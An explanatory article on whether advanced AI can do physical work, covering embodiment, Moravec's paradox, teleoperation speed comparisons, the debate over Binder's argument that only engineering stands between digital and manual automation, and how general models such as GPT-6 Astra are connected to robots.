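# Can Advanced AI Act in the Physical Economy? Robots, Factories, Materials, Transport and Energy as Constraints

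## What it takes for an AI system to act in the physical world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, and its output is information, such as text, code, images or numbers. To build a wall or get a stopped machine running again, someone or something has to turn that information into physical force, and for most manual work that is still a person. By late 2026 AI systems did much of the work that people do at a computer, but machines did little of the varied work that people do by hand.

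AI systems themselves need chips, buildings and power equipment, which people make, install and repair. An AI system that could do every job a person can do remotely by computer would still depend on human physical labor. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary engineering would be enough to end that dependence, and how quickly that could happen given the limits of factories, mines, transport and power plants.

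### A body for thinking, for learning and for acting

Embodiment means having a body, with sensors to perceive the physical world and actuators, such as motors, to change it. An AI system might need a body to be intelligent at all, to get training data, or simply to do things. People arguing about robots often switch between these reasons, although evidence about one may not settle the others.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a research programme on the idea that intelligence requires a body. Brooks (1990) called this the physical grounding hypothesis in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. An intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world, so its builder must connect it to that world with sensors and actuators; typed input and output are not enough. His opponents treated intelligence as the manipulation of symbols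 whose meaning only a human observer knew. In the same year, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the related "symbol grounding problem" of how the symbol "red" can mean anything to a computer that has never seen red. Embodied cognition is a broader school of thought, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied cognition* (2011) defines cognition as embodied when it depends deeply on features of the body beyond the brain.

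Language models made the strong version of this position much harder to hold, because they became fluent by learning from text, without having bodies. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks granted that they had succeeded "with none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world".

Philosophers have since explored why thought might not require a body. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses and begins by thinking about arithmetic. He finds nothing in current cognitive science that rules out such a being. With language, it could also think about water or Barack Obama, because the words would reach it from speakers who have dealt with them. But it would only partly grasp colours and bodily movements, and Chalmers does not claim that language models think.

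In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue instead that symbols must be tied to an outside environment with consistent rules, but that this environment can be digital. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on how they define intelligence (motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience). They grant that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence does not require physical intuition. Many manual jobs, however, do require physical intuition.

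A body can also matter as a source of training data. Language models learn from text that people had already written, but robots need data that links what a machine sensed to how it moved and what happened on contact. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that this data does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. The survey *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025) compares two leading robot datasets, with 130,000 and 650,000 demonstrations, to a collection of 5.75 billion captioned images. The units differ, since one demonstration holds many images and movements, but the collection has almost nine thousand images for every demonstration in the larger robot dataset, which is a large enough gap to allow for that difference.

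Video of people at work only partly makes up for the shortage of robot training data. In Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg says that images of people doing things don't show their detailed motions. Data from different robots is also harder to combine than text. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) compares each robot body to a separate vocabulary of sensations and movements, whereas language models all work with the same languages.

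An AI system may have complete information about a bolt and still have no way to loosen it. Whether AI can act in the physical economy is mainly a question about embodiment in the plain sense of having a body to act with, which raises no puzzle about minds. The data shortage matters because an AI system with a body can do little without the skill to use it.

### One repair, step by step

Suppose that a cooling-water pump fails in a factory and an AI system has to get it replaced.

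| Step | Information work | Work that needs a body |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Read pressure, vibration and temperature signals; infer a worn bearing | Look, listen and touch where no sensor sits |
| Plan | Choose between repair and replacement; find the manual; put the steps in order | None |
| Fetch parts | Find a matching pump and order it | Carry it from the store to the site |
| Move | Decide which valves to close | Close them, lock off the power, drain the line, undo the bolts, lift the pump out |
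| Feel | Interpret force readings | Sense whether a thread has caught or a gasket sits flat |
| Correct | Work out what to do about a seized bolt | Oil it, change grip, try again |
| Verify | Compare the new readings with normal ones | Restart the pump, look for leaks, tighten |

The work in the middle column can be done remotely if somebody has fitted the sensors. But the steps can't be fully separated, because much of the information a planner needs comes from doing the physical work. For example, a fitter learns that a bolt has seized by trying to turn it, and then the plan changes.

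Robot foundation models are neural networks that engineers train on many tasks and adapt to new ones. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, finds that robots with different bodies can often share plans and an understanding of the task. But for each new body, engineers must still connect the plan to skills the robot has, match the commands to its control system, get stable contact with the object, and make the robot stop safely and recover when something goes wrong. Even for lifting a cup, a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp.

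Domae and colleagues also sorted 21 systems and families of methods by the stage at which the main work remained. They placed none under safety and recovery, and took this as a sign that recovery is not yet a central research target. The sorting required judgement, and all three coders agreed on the stage in only 10 of the 21 cases, though most disagreements were between neighbouring stages. A plant manager would care a great deal about recovery, which in the pump job means dealing with a sheared bolt while the line is half drained.

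### People, specialised machines and general-purpose robots

An AI system can get the right-hand column done by instructing people, by running specialised machines or by running general-purpose robots.

An AI system needs no new hardware beyond a phone to instruct people. For example, it can find a fault and talk a fitter through the repair. Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent that works this way online, asking a cooperative human to act for it, and reason that it could do whatever that human can. The AI system still depends on human labour, because the fitter supplies hands, a sense of touch and know-how that nobody has written down.

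Specialised machines do one job, or a few, in surroundings that engineers have arranged to suit them. Millions of robots already work on factory floors this way. Arranging the surroundings can be expensive. *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, gives the example of automatic guided vehicles. Most of them followed wires under the floor, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install and fixed the routes, so the vehicles were worth the money only in large, very stable factories. A company that wanted a specialised machine to replace pumps would design the plant around that job, with identical pumps on rails, quick-release couplings and a gantry to lift the old pump out. That is feasible in a new plant but much less so in a forty-year-old one.

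General-purpose robots are meant to work in unmodified workplaces, which makes the robots themselves harder to build. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) described a mass-produced machine that would take on new jobs through new software, as a personal computer does. Several companies now pursue this idea with humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, on the reasoning that stairs, doors and tools already fit that shape. Brooks quotes the chief executive of one of them, Figure, who contrasts making millions of different types of robot with making a single humanoid that serves "millions of tasks". Brooks calls it fantasy to expect humanoids to do manual jobs as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. A human shape also does not make a robot general-purpose, and Scientific American found working humanoids doing narrow jobs, such as carrying containers around a warehouse.

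### The parts of a robot and the loop that joins them

Specialised and general robots have much the same kinds of parts. Sensors measure the surroundings and the robot's own state. They include cameras, laser and sonar range finders, contact switches, and gauges for joint angle and force. Actuators, usually electric motors or hydraulic cylinders, turn commands into motion or force. The end effector, at the tip of the arm, may be a gripper, a suction cup, a welding torch or a hand with fingers. According to Brooks, the most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper of the mid-1960s, which has two fingers that move together and apart, and one German manufacturer sells more than a thousand varieties of it.

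Feedback control joins these parts. A controller compares what a sensor measures with what the task requires and sends the actuator a correction. In the simplest form,

$$u = K(r - y)$$

where $r$ is the wanted value, $y$ the measured one, $K$ a constant that the engineer chooses, and $u$ the correction. If an arm should press a gasket down with 20 newtons and the sensor reads 14, the difference is 6 and the arm pushes harder. Then the controller measures again. With $K$ too large the arm overshoots and may crack the part, and with $K$ too small it responds sluggishly.

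The control loop has to run fast, and it can do useful work without any reasoning. Allen, the first of the MIT robots that Brooks described in 1990, treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance. It moved in the direction of the combined force, and a separate reflex halted it if something stood directly ahead. Most of the laboratory's robots ran on a clock that ticked 25 times a second. An AI model that takes a second to answer is far too slow to run such a loop, so if it does the planning, it needs a fast, simple controller beneath it.

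In teleoperation, a person steers the machine remotely, taking the planner's place. Companies use it both to get work done and to collect training data. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted by Brooks, says that an operator guides the robot through an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and engineers then train a neural network to imitate the recordings. There is no standard way to relay the forces at the robot's wrist to the operator, who also has little control over individual fingers. Holson guesses from videos that the resulting precision is one to three centimetres. That is enough for folding towels, but starting a bolt in its thread requires much greater precision.

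### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is roboticists' old name for the contrast between the two columns of the pump table. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Moravec used chess to illustrate how far robotics lagged behind computing. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's hundred best players, but they needed a person to type in the moves. The only machine available to find and move the physical pieces was complex and unreliable, he reported. He estimated that an average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

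He explained the pattern by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it badly. Everyone shares the older skills, so people don't notice how remarkable they are.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) keeps the core of this argument and corrects some of the rest. He argues that evolution could improve the brain's design and its way of learning but could not have stored the skills themselves in the genes, because the human genome holds about 400 megabytes while the brain's connections would need something like 100 terabytes. He also argues that a skill's age alone does not make it hard for AI. Basic communication is old, yet computers easily outdo people at exchanging data,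 so a skill must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction. Erdil expected AI to automate mathematics, research and programming early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Two years later that ordering has held up well, and a pump fitter's work falls in the later group.

Others doubt that Moravec's paradox is a law. Five years before Moravec's book, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called the idea a "myth" in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983). He traced it to a split between researchers working on problem-solving and those working on pattern recognition. Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has tested it. A fair test would sample all tasks, including the many that are easy for both people and machines (tic-tac-toe) and the many that are hard for both (predicting stock prices). Researchers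 find those tasks dull and leave them out, so the ones that remain almost inevitably fit the paradox. The essay *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* attributes much the same bias to memory, since people recall the surprising cases.

Narayanan's best evidence is computer vision, which was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning on graphics chips suddenly improved object recognition around 2012. The main scientific ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published. Another part of Narayanan's case now looks weaker. He wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research was still very much unsolved, but AI systems have since produced a great deal of new mathematics.

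Vision shows that a skill can be ancient and vital to survival and still be automated quickly once the computing power and data are available. Manual skill may not follow the same path, because the images were already on the internet and the records of touch and force are not. Erdil's account allows for the rapid progress in vision, since he expects a task to be automated sooner when AI systems can train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. The evolutionary explanation and the data shortage both predict that robots would lag behind chatbots, so the lag alone is not evidence for one over the other. They differ on what would happen if somebody collected robot data on a very large scale. Progress could be as abrupt as it was in vision if the main problem is a lack of data, but the same data would help much less if the main problem is evolution's head start.

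## The argument that only engineering stands between digital and physical work

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do the work people do at a computer could soon do the work they do by hand as well. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI that can handle the jobs people do and competes with them on cost. He assumes no new technology beyond that. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

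1. An AI system that can do every remote job can also control a machine.
2. Existing machines can do skilled physical work when their controller is competent.
3. Where the machines fall short, engineers can redesign the tools and the workplace.
4. So the automation of physical work requires engineering, but no scientific discovery.

Binder needs this conclusion because his forecast of very fast industrial growth assumes that machines can replace human labour throughout industry. The premises are fairly strong as claims about what is possible, but much weaker as claims about how soon that replacement will happen or what it will cost.

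### Steering a robot is a remote job

Whether the first premise is true depends mostly on what counts as a remote job. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, a longer version of the argument, Binder takes AGI to mean a system that can automate essentially all remote tasks. He points out that people already drive cars, perform surgery and operate robots from a distance. A person who steers a robot from another building receives pictures and sends commands, much like any other remote worker. If AGI must do every remote job, it must do this one too, so the premise is true almost by definition.

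That definition leaves open when AGI will arrive. If an AI system in 2028 can write any software and keep a company's accounts but fumbles when it steers a remote gripper, it is not yet AGI by this definition. So someone who expects AGI soon because AI is improving quickly at programming can't use the same date for robots. The definition also sets a modest standard of physical skill, because the AI system only has to match a person working through a robot, who is usually much slower than a person using bare hands.

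Binder says that one could "gerrymander" machine operation out of the definition of AGI, so that it covers only programming and paperwork. The premise then becomes an empirical claim that an AI system good at office work will also be able to run machines, which Binder expects to be true. He argues that jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation demand real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning. A system with those skills could learn to operate most machines, just as people become passable with unfamiliar controls within hours and proficient within months.

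This reasoning has a gap, because AI systems may be skilled at digital work without being skilled at physical work. A mechanical engineer can spend an afternoon designing a bracket at a computer without having to react in real time, as she would when handling an object. She also learned to handle objects as a small child, so in people the two kinds of skill nearly always come together. By August 2026, AI systems were producing original proofs of long-open mathematical problems, while Binder himself called autonomous control of humanoids crude.

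Large AI models are also too slow to run a robot's control loop directly. Binder doubts this is a hard limit, since several robot companies already put a fast model beneath the slow one. He also argues that most hand skill lies in contacts lasting a second or two, so a fleet of robot arms or a simulator could practise vast numbers of them.

His estimate of how fast people learn seems about right for simple equipment. In *TeleopLab* (2025), students taking measurements with a remote arm needed about 140 seconds per attempt at first and 60 to 80 seconds by the fortieth. Harder work takes longer to learn. *Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance?* (Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) examined the Joint European Torus (JET), an experimental fusion reactor in England where operators did repairs with a two-armed manipulator. Even strictly selected operators could need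 two years to become experts, although one with 12 months' experience worked as fast as one with 33. An AI system might need just as much practice, but only once, because its developers could copy the result.

### What machines can do with a person at the controls

The evidence for the second premise goes back to the 1940s, when engineers began to handle radioactive material from behind shields. Argonne National Laboratory built an electric manipulator with a separate switch for each motion. Operators worked it largely by trial and error, according to *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* (Goertz, 1961). Goertz's group at Argonne then turned to pairs of linked arms. The operator moved one arm, the other copied it behind the shield, and the operator could feel when the far arm pushed against something. Goertz estimated that the linked arms were about ten times faster than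 the switches. One manufacturer, Central Research Laboratories, has since installed more than 7,800 remote manipulators in 22 countries, according to NEI Magazine's *Getting a handle on improved operation*.

Other industries took up remote control. Binder mentions remotely controlled submersibles that built underwater structures, and surgeons who operate through robots. Japanese contractors first drove construction machines remotely in 1969, during emergency work on a river, and have since done so at nearly 200 sites, many after eruptions and earthquakes. At the JET fusion experiment, operators remotely welded, cut screw threads and handled parts weighing up to 250 kilograms.

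Machines can do skilled work, then, but how slowly? Goertz passed on a measurement by the US Aerospace Medical Laboratory of Argonne's best-known manipulator. Several later studies give a comparison with ordinary work:

- Yamauchi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Leading to Reduced Construction Productivity in Unmanned Construction*, had four experienced drivers move a weight with an excavator, from the cab and by remote control.
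- Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, had sixteen people, from eye surgeons to novices, reach targets inside a simulated eye.
- For *TeleDex* (2026), seven newcomers steered a robot hand with a phone on the wrist.
- *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compares four ways of steering a pair of robot arms through ten household tasks, such as folding a towel.
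- Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, took a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, to a working building site. The operator sat at a desk with a headset and foot pedals.

| Remote task | Compared with | How many times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Handling with a nuclear manipulator (Goertz) | Bare hands | 6 to 10 |
| Moving a weight with an excavator (Yamauchi and colleagues) | The same excavator, driven from the cab | 2.2 |
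| Reaching targets in a simulated eye (Hoxha and colleagues) | The same instrument, held by hand | 3 |
| Moving objects, pressing piano keys, opening an egg box (*TeleDex*) | A person demonstrating the task by hand | 2.7 to 3.6 |
| Ten household tasks (*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation*) | Bare hands | 4 to 17 |
| Painting a sheet of paper with a roller (Ali Pour and colleagues) | A person with a roller | 3 |
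| Carrying a trowel four metres (Ali Pour and colleagues) | A person carrying it | 18 |

The excavator trial is the most informative about control because it used the same machine throughout. Yamauchi and colleagues changed one condition at a time. When drivers watched camera footage instead of looking out of the cab, the task took 33 to 94 per cent longer than normal. Replacing the usual seat and levers with a remote joystick added another 23 to 105 per cent of the normal time. Losing the feel of the machine's tilt and vibration made little difference.

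Four drivers are a small sample, but self-driving excavators support the same explanation. The excavator in *AES* (2020) took about 6 per cent longer per load than a human operator, but filled its bucket fuller. The one in *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* (2023) needed 32 seconds per scoop, compared with about 30 for people in a different study. Most of the delay in remote digging therefore seems to come from the link between the person and the machine, which an AI system would not need. These results are weak evidence about work done by hand, because excavator drivers dig with a bucket.

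The humanoid's physical limits are harder to separate from the limits of its controls. Carrying the trowel was slow partly because the operator had to keep repositioning the robot. A fifth of the painting attempts failed, mostly because the robot gripped the roller poorly, which a better controller might have prevented. But the motors also overheated in long sessions, which limits how much work any controller can get from them. In the eye study, some of the slowness came from a speed limit the engineers had set, and participants were still getting faster after four trials.

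In the household tasks, better software made operators almost as reliable with the same robot as they were by hand, but most of the gap in speed remained. In one set-up, a neural network trained on earlier attempts stiffened the operator's controls whenever a movement looked likely to fail. Operators then succeeded in 394 of 400 attempts, compared with 309 using a virtual-reality headset and 397 using their own hands. They still took about four to nine times as long as they did by hand.

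Slowness matters less if a robot can work around the clock. It would work 168 hours a week, compared with a person's 40, so it would get more done even at a third of the person's speed. At an eighteenth of the speed, it would take more than four robots to replace one worker.

A larger problem is that researchers time only the tasks a machine can do, so the average slowdown leaves out the tasks it can't. Ali Pour and colleagues chose tasks to suit the robot's strength and grip. Goertz thought even his average of an eightfold slowdown was optimistic, because the hand could do many things that the manipulator could not do "in an infinite period of time".

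### Bad bodies or bad brains?

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots do little useful work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about why. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, leans towards blaming the robots' AI rather than their hardware. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, thinks the hardware is also far from good enough, because the robots handle objects much less well than people do, use too much energy and cost too much to repair.

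Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, helps show whether a robot's body or its software is the limit. If the person completes a task, the body is good enough and the robot lacks only the software to do it alone. For example, a remote operator has used NEO, a household humanoid, to load a dishwasher and fold laundry, so its body can do those chores. If the person fails, the fault could lie in the body or in the cameras and controls used to operate it.

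Binder therefore treats teleoperation as a lower bound on what robot bodies can do. He adds that poor software has held back robot bodies, since there was little reason to build a capable body that nothing could control. That is plausible, but a lower bound can't establish that the real limit is high enough. The demonstrations so far suggest that software is the main obstacle in light, unhurried work. They include very little heavy or forceful work, and almost no evidence on whether a body would last through months of it, so for those jobs the body may be an obstacle too.

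Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that today's robots could not do everything people do, even if a superintelligent AI produced perfectly realistic simulations and found the best possible way to control them. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could lift 9 and the Shadow hand, sold as the world's most advanced, only 4. Robot hands also have far fewer touch sensors than human hands, and electric motors perform poorly when shrunk to fit a finger.

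The British research agency ARIA is funding attempts to overcome these limits, including artificial muscles, pressure-sensitive skins and replacements for gearboxes. AI could propose designs for all of them, but somebody would still have to make the material and test whether it survived a month of hard use. How much this would slow progress depends on how far simulation can replace physical trials, which Inference Magazine leaves open.

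A reader commented on the article that a superintelligent AI would not have to wait for robotics research because it could pilot existing machines, which people learn to do within hours. This is a good answer to worries about a lack of training data, but better piloting would not enable a robotic hand built to lift 4 kilograms to lift 20.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are judging different goals. Inference Magazine considers what it would take to automate every human task, while Binder considers only the tasks that heavy industry needs and expects today's machines to fail at a few per cent of them. He also notes that industrial arms can lift up to 2,300 kilograms. Robots can already be strong, but nobody has yet combined strength and dexterity in something the size of a hand.

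In the forum discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one participant answers "neither", because people are still much cheaper than robots for many jobs. Another replies that these causes are connected, since perfect software would let a cheap robot do work that now requires better sensors, custom grippers and a carefully controlled workplace. If so, better AI would also lower hardware costs, but only for tasks that cheap hardware can physically do.

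### Redesigning the work

Binder's main answer to the weakness of robot hands is that engineers can reduce the need for them. For example, they can bolt a welding torch to a robot arm so that nothing has to grip it. He agrees with Brooks that robot hands lack a human sense of touch, but calls the point largely academic. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers operated by a cable, and he expects AI systems to be at least as resourceful.

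Binder also tries to measure how much work must be done by hand. He took the occupations that a self-expanding industrial economy would require and used a US government database to break them into tasks. By his classification, more than half of the labour is either unnecessary in such an economy or possible remotely. Another 6 per cent is driving vehicles and operating machines such as cranes, and 8 per cent is inspecting things and reading instruments. The remaining 33 per cent needs movement and manual skill. About half of that manual work is in factories, a third is outdoors, and the rest is mostly maintenance and repair.

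Factories are the easiest to redesign. Automatic screwdriving stations, for instance, detect a crossed thread from the turning force, where a person would rely on feel. For installation and repair, Binder suggests delivering whole electrical rooms ready-made from a factory and replacing failed modules instead of fixing them in place. He is least confident about floppy cables and about fasteners that a worker can feel but not see. He says he has not graded construction tasks one by one. His percentages are a reasonable first estimate of where the difficulty lies, but a weaker guide to how much of it redesign would remove.

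Lee accepts much of this argument. He says that if cheap, reliable humanoids had poor hands, people might have to redesign the world's machines with "bigger knobs", but the robots could still do most tasks.

JET is a useful test because its engineers had already designed parts for remote handling. The wall tiles that Boessenkool and colleagues studied had a central pin to guide them into place and a fitting for the robot's two hands to hold. An experienced operator typically installed one in under three minutes when nothing went wrong. Snags still took up 30 per cent of the time over 50 tiles. Most were slight misalignments that jammed a bolt or a dowel, and on one tile they added 28 minutes. The four longest delays happened with a trainee at the controls, so more skilled control would have helped. The tiles were also a compromise, because they had to fit onto parts already inside the reactor.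 Boessenkool and colleagues believe that a completely new design would have been much easier to handle.

Most of the world's equipment is in the same position as those tiles, or a worse one, because it already exists and was designed for human hands. Owners can replace it, adapt it or keep paying people to maintain it. Redesigning jobs can run into a similar problem. One participant in the forum discussion proposes replacing a janitor with a fleet of simple machines, each doing one of a hundred tasks. This might not require any new inventions, but somebody would have to buy, store and repair the machines.

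### Three meanings of "only engineering"

Binder concludes that the remaining work is "engineering rather than new science". Saying that a problem is only engineering can mean that it needs no new science, will take little time, or will cost little money. Binder thinks that design would add only a modest delay, because engineers could improve the robots during the several years that factories would need to build enough of them. He also expects robots to be cheap to make.

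Binder could be right about the science and wrong about how much time and money the engineering would take. Lee compares the problem to flight. Aircraft outdo birds in some ways, but nobody is close to knowing how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Birds show that the laws of physics allow it, but finding out how could still take decades and a great deal of money. Lee suspects that the human hand may be a similar case, because living tissue, unlike steel and plastic, repairs itself after a cut.

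If "no new science" means only that known physics allows something, it is true of every manual job, since people already do them all. That claim is weak and gives no indication of when machines will do those jobs. A stronger claim would be that engineers already know which materials and mechanisms to use. This is largely true for factory arms but not for artificial muscles, and whether ARIA's projects count as engineering or science is partly a matter of taste.

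The comparison with flight also supports Binder's argument. Planes can't land on branches as birds do, so people built runways, and airlines now carry billions of passengers. Redesigning factories around robots is the same kind of solution, but building the world's airports took decades and enormous expense.

Lee's own example of engineering that took longer than expected is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. When he saw it working on a university campus, he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, Starship was much larger, but the robots were still not everywhere. Lee attributes the delay to some mix of reliability, repairs, human labour for maintenance and thin profits, and doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. For humanoids, he expects 10 to 20 years between the first prototype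 with full human abilities and hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired robots.

Human engineers set the pace in that example. Binder expects AI systems that operate robots to report exactly what went wrong and to design better robots, which should shorten the process. Some steps would shorten less than others, since a new joint still has to run for a long time before anyone knows how it wears.

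Remote manipulators have worked since the 1940s, but cost limited their use. As Binder observes, they were worth using only where a person could not be present. Elsewhere, it made no sense to pay an operator to do a job slowly through an expensive machine when the operator could walk over and do it by hand. A cheap AI operator would remove the wage, but the machine would still have to be bought and maintained.

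Cotra asks whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, since the answer would help to separate these possibilities. If someone could, engineers already know how, and the remaining problem is to make the hand cheaper as production grows. If no one could, engineers lack knowledge that a larger budget might not quickly supply. Neither Cotra nor Lee claims to know the answer.

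## Can AI models control robots?

Binder's first premise is that an AI system able to do every remote job can also control a machine. This became much easier to test in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model for writing, programming and using a computer. People soon began connecting it to robots. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee asked Astra to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm and got a very good one on the fifth try. Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots, ahead of models that robotics companies had built only to control robots.

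Engineers can put an AI model in charge of a robot in two main ways. They can train a model on recordings of robots until it produces the movements itself. Or they can connect a general model such as Astra to software tools. The model then decides what to do, uses the tools to move the robot, looks at the result and tries again.

### Models that learn movements from robot data

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out robot movements. Google researchers built the first one, RT-2, in 2023. They started from a language model that could also interpret images, so it already knew what a banana was, and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. It works in a loop:

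1. A camera photographs the table, and the model receives the picture with an instruction, such as to move the banana to the number 3.
2. The model returns a series of numbers, which give the position and rotation the gripper should have next.
3. Conventional software works out which joint angles would put the gripper there, and the motors turn the joints.
4. The camera takes another picture.

Training is mostly imitation. Engineers give the model a moment from a recording, compare the movement it predicts with the one the operator made, and adjust the network to reduce the difference. The model can pick up habits that are hard to write down, such as how to tilt a gripper as it closes on a mug. But what it learns depends heavily on what the recordings contain. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of general models steering robots, notes that even recent specialised models usually struggle in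 unfamiliar settings until engineers train them on the specific task.

The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Later models are faster, partly because they predict several movements at a time, called a "chunk". In the set-up used in *PICA* (2026), π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, predicts ten steps at once, and the robot carries out five of them before the model predicts again from new camera images.

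Some newer models also learn to predict what the cameras will see after each movement. Engineers call these world action models and can train them on ordinary video as well as robot recordings. One example is Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), which has 7 billion parameters and builds on a model for images, video and audio.

### General models that write code and use tools

Researchers were using general models as planners before RT-2. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag and driving to the spill. Other software had to turn each step into movement, which Williams says turned out to be harder.

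*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) divides the modern version into three layers. The top layer is a general model inside a "harness" of ordinary software that supplies it with images, a memory and a list of tools. The middle layer contains skills, such as finding an object in a picture, planning a path around obstacles or closing a gripper on a handle. A vision-language-action model can be one of these skills. The bottom layer keeps the body stable and drives the motors, and it continues to run while the general model is processing.

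In one example, someone asks a robot to fetch a blue cup. The general model uses one tool to locate the cup and another to grasp it. The grasping tool reports success, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The model infers that the handle was hiding the grasp point, views the cup from another side and tries a different grip. Meanwhile, a separate monitor watches for anything urgent, such as a person stepping into the workspace, and can stop the robot without waiting for the model.

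The general model can also send gripper positions itself, or write a short program that carries out several movements, instead of using ready-made skills. In one entry in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, Astra controlled the robot in 14 of the tasks (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026). Astra wrote programs that measured positions from depth images and sent the robot one goal at a time, such as a place to drive to. If the arm didn't reach its goal, Astra received the result and planned again.

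Nvidia's ASPIRE system also keeps what it learns for later tasks. According to iFeng's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), a coding agent writes a control program, and while the robot runs it, software records which objects the system recognised on camera, which grips it considered, the arm's path and any collisions. After a failure, the agent reviews the recording to find the cause, such as a misidentified object, an off-centre grip or a target out of reach. It then corrects the program, runs it again, and saves successful fixes in a library of skills.

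With Astra as its model, ASPIRE succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts at 80 tasks in LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark. In *PICA*, Astra chose movements itself on the related LIBERO benchmark and succeeded in 15 of 40 trials. This is not a controlled comparison, because the tasks were different and ASPIRE could debug its programs. Still, such a large gap suggests that Astra's performance depends heavily on the software around it.

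### Slow planning and fast movement

Two measures of speed are easy to confuse. Control frequency is how many commands a second the robot's body receives, while delay is how long the model takes to make a decision. If a robot keeps moving while the model thinks, the number of commands it must carry out before the next decision arrives is

$$N = f \times d$$

where $f$ is the control frequency and $d$ the delay in seconds. At 50 commands a second and a delay of a tenth of a second, that is five commands, and little can go wrong in the meantime. Astra took 18.56 seconds on average to answer a direct request in Nvidia's tests, according to Techkoll's *OpenAI upplöser sitt robotteam för andra gången* (2026). At the same frequency the robot would have to carry out 928 commands based on an old picture.

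In practice, the robot stands still while it waits for the model's next instruction. That is fine when it is handling a cup on a table, but not when it is in mid-stride. The robot company Galbot tested this in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), where Astra guided a simulated walking robot over an obstacle course. A 30-second run took 250 calls to the model at almost 40 seconds each, or about 2.8 hours in total, and the simulation was paused during each call. Even so, none of five attempts reached the goal. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that when someone tried to have Astra control a four-legged robot's gait 50 times a second, the attempt lasted only five seconds.

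The usual approach is to have a slow model plan and a fast one control the robot's movements. *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (2026) tests this on RoboMME, a set of simulated tasks that require the robot to remember what it saw earlier. Astra makes a plan at the start, and a vision-language-action model carries it out. A monitoring model checks progress after every chunk of movement, and the system calls Astra again only at certain points, such as when the timing of a button press matters. The system succeeded in 79 per cent of episodes, with fewer than four calls to Astra and about 81 seconds per episode.

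*PICA* trains the fast model to signal when it needs help. Before each movement, the software checks π0.5's internal state and its proposed movement. If at least four of the last five checks indicate trouble, Astra intervenes.

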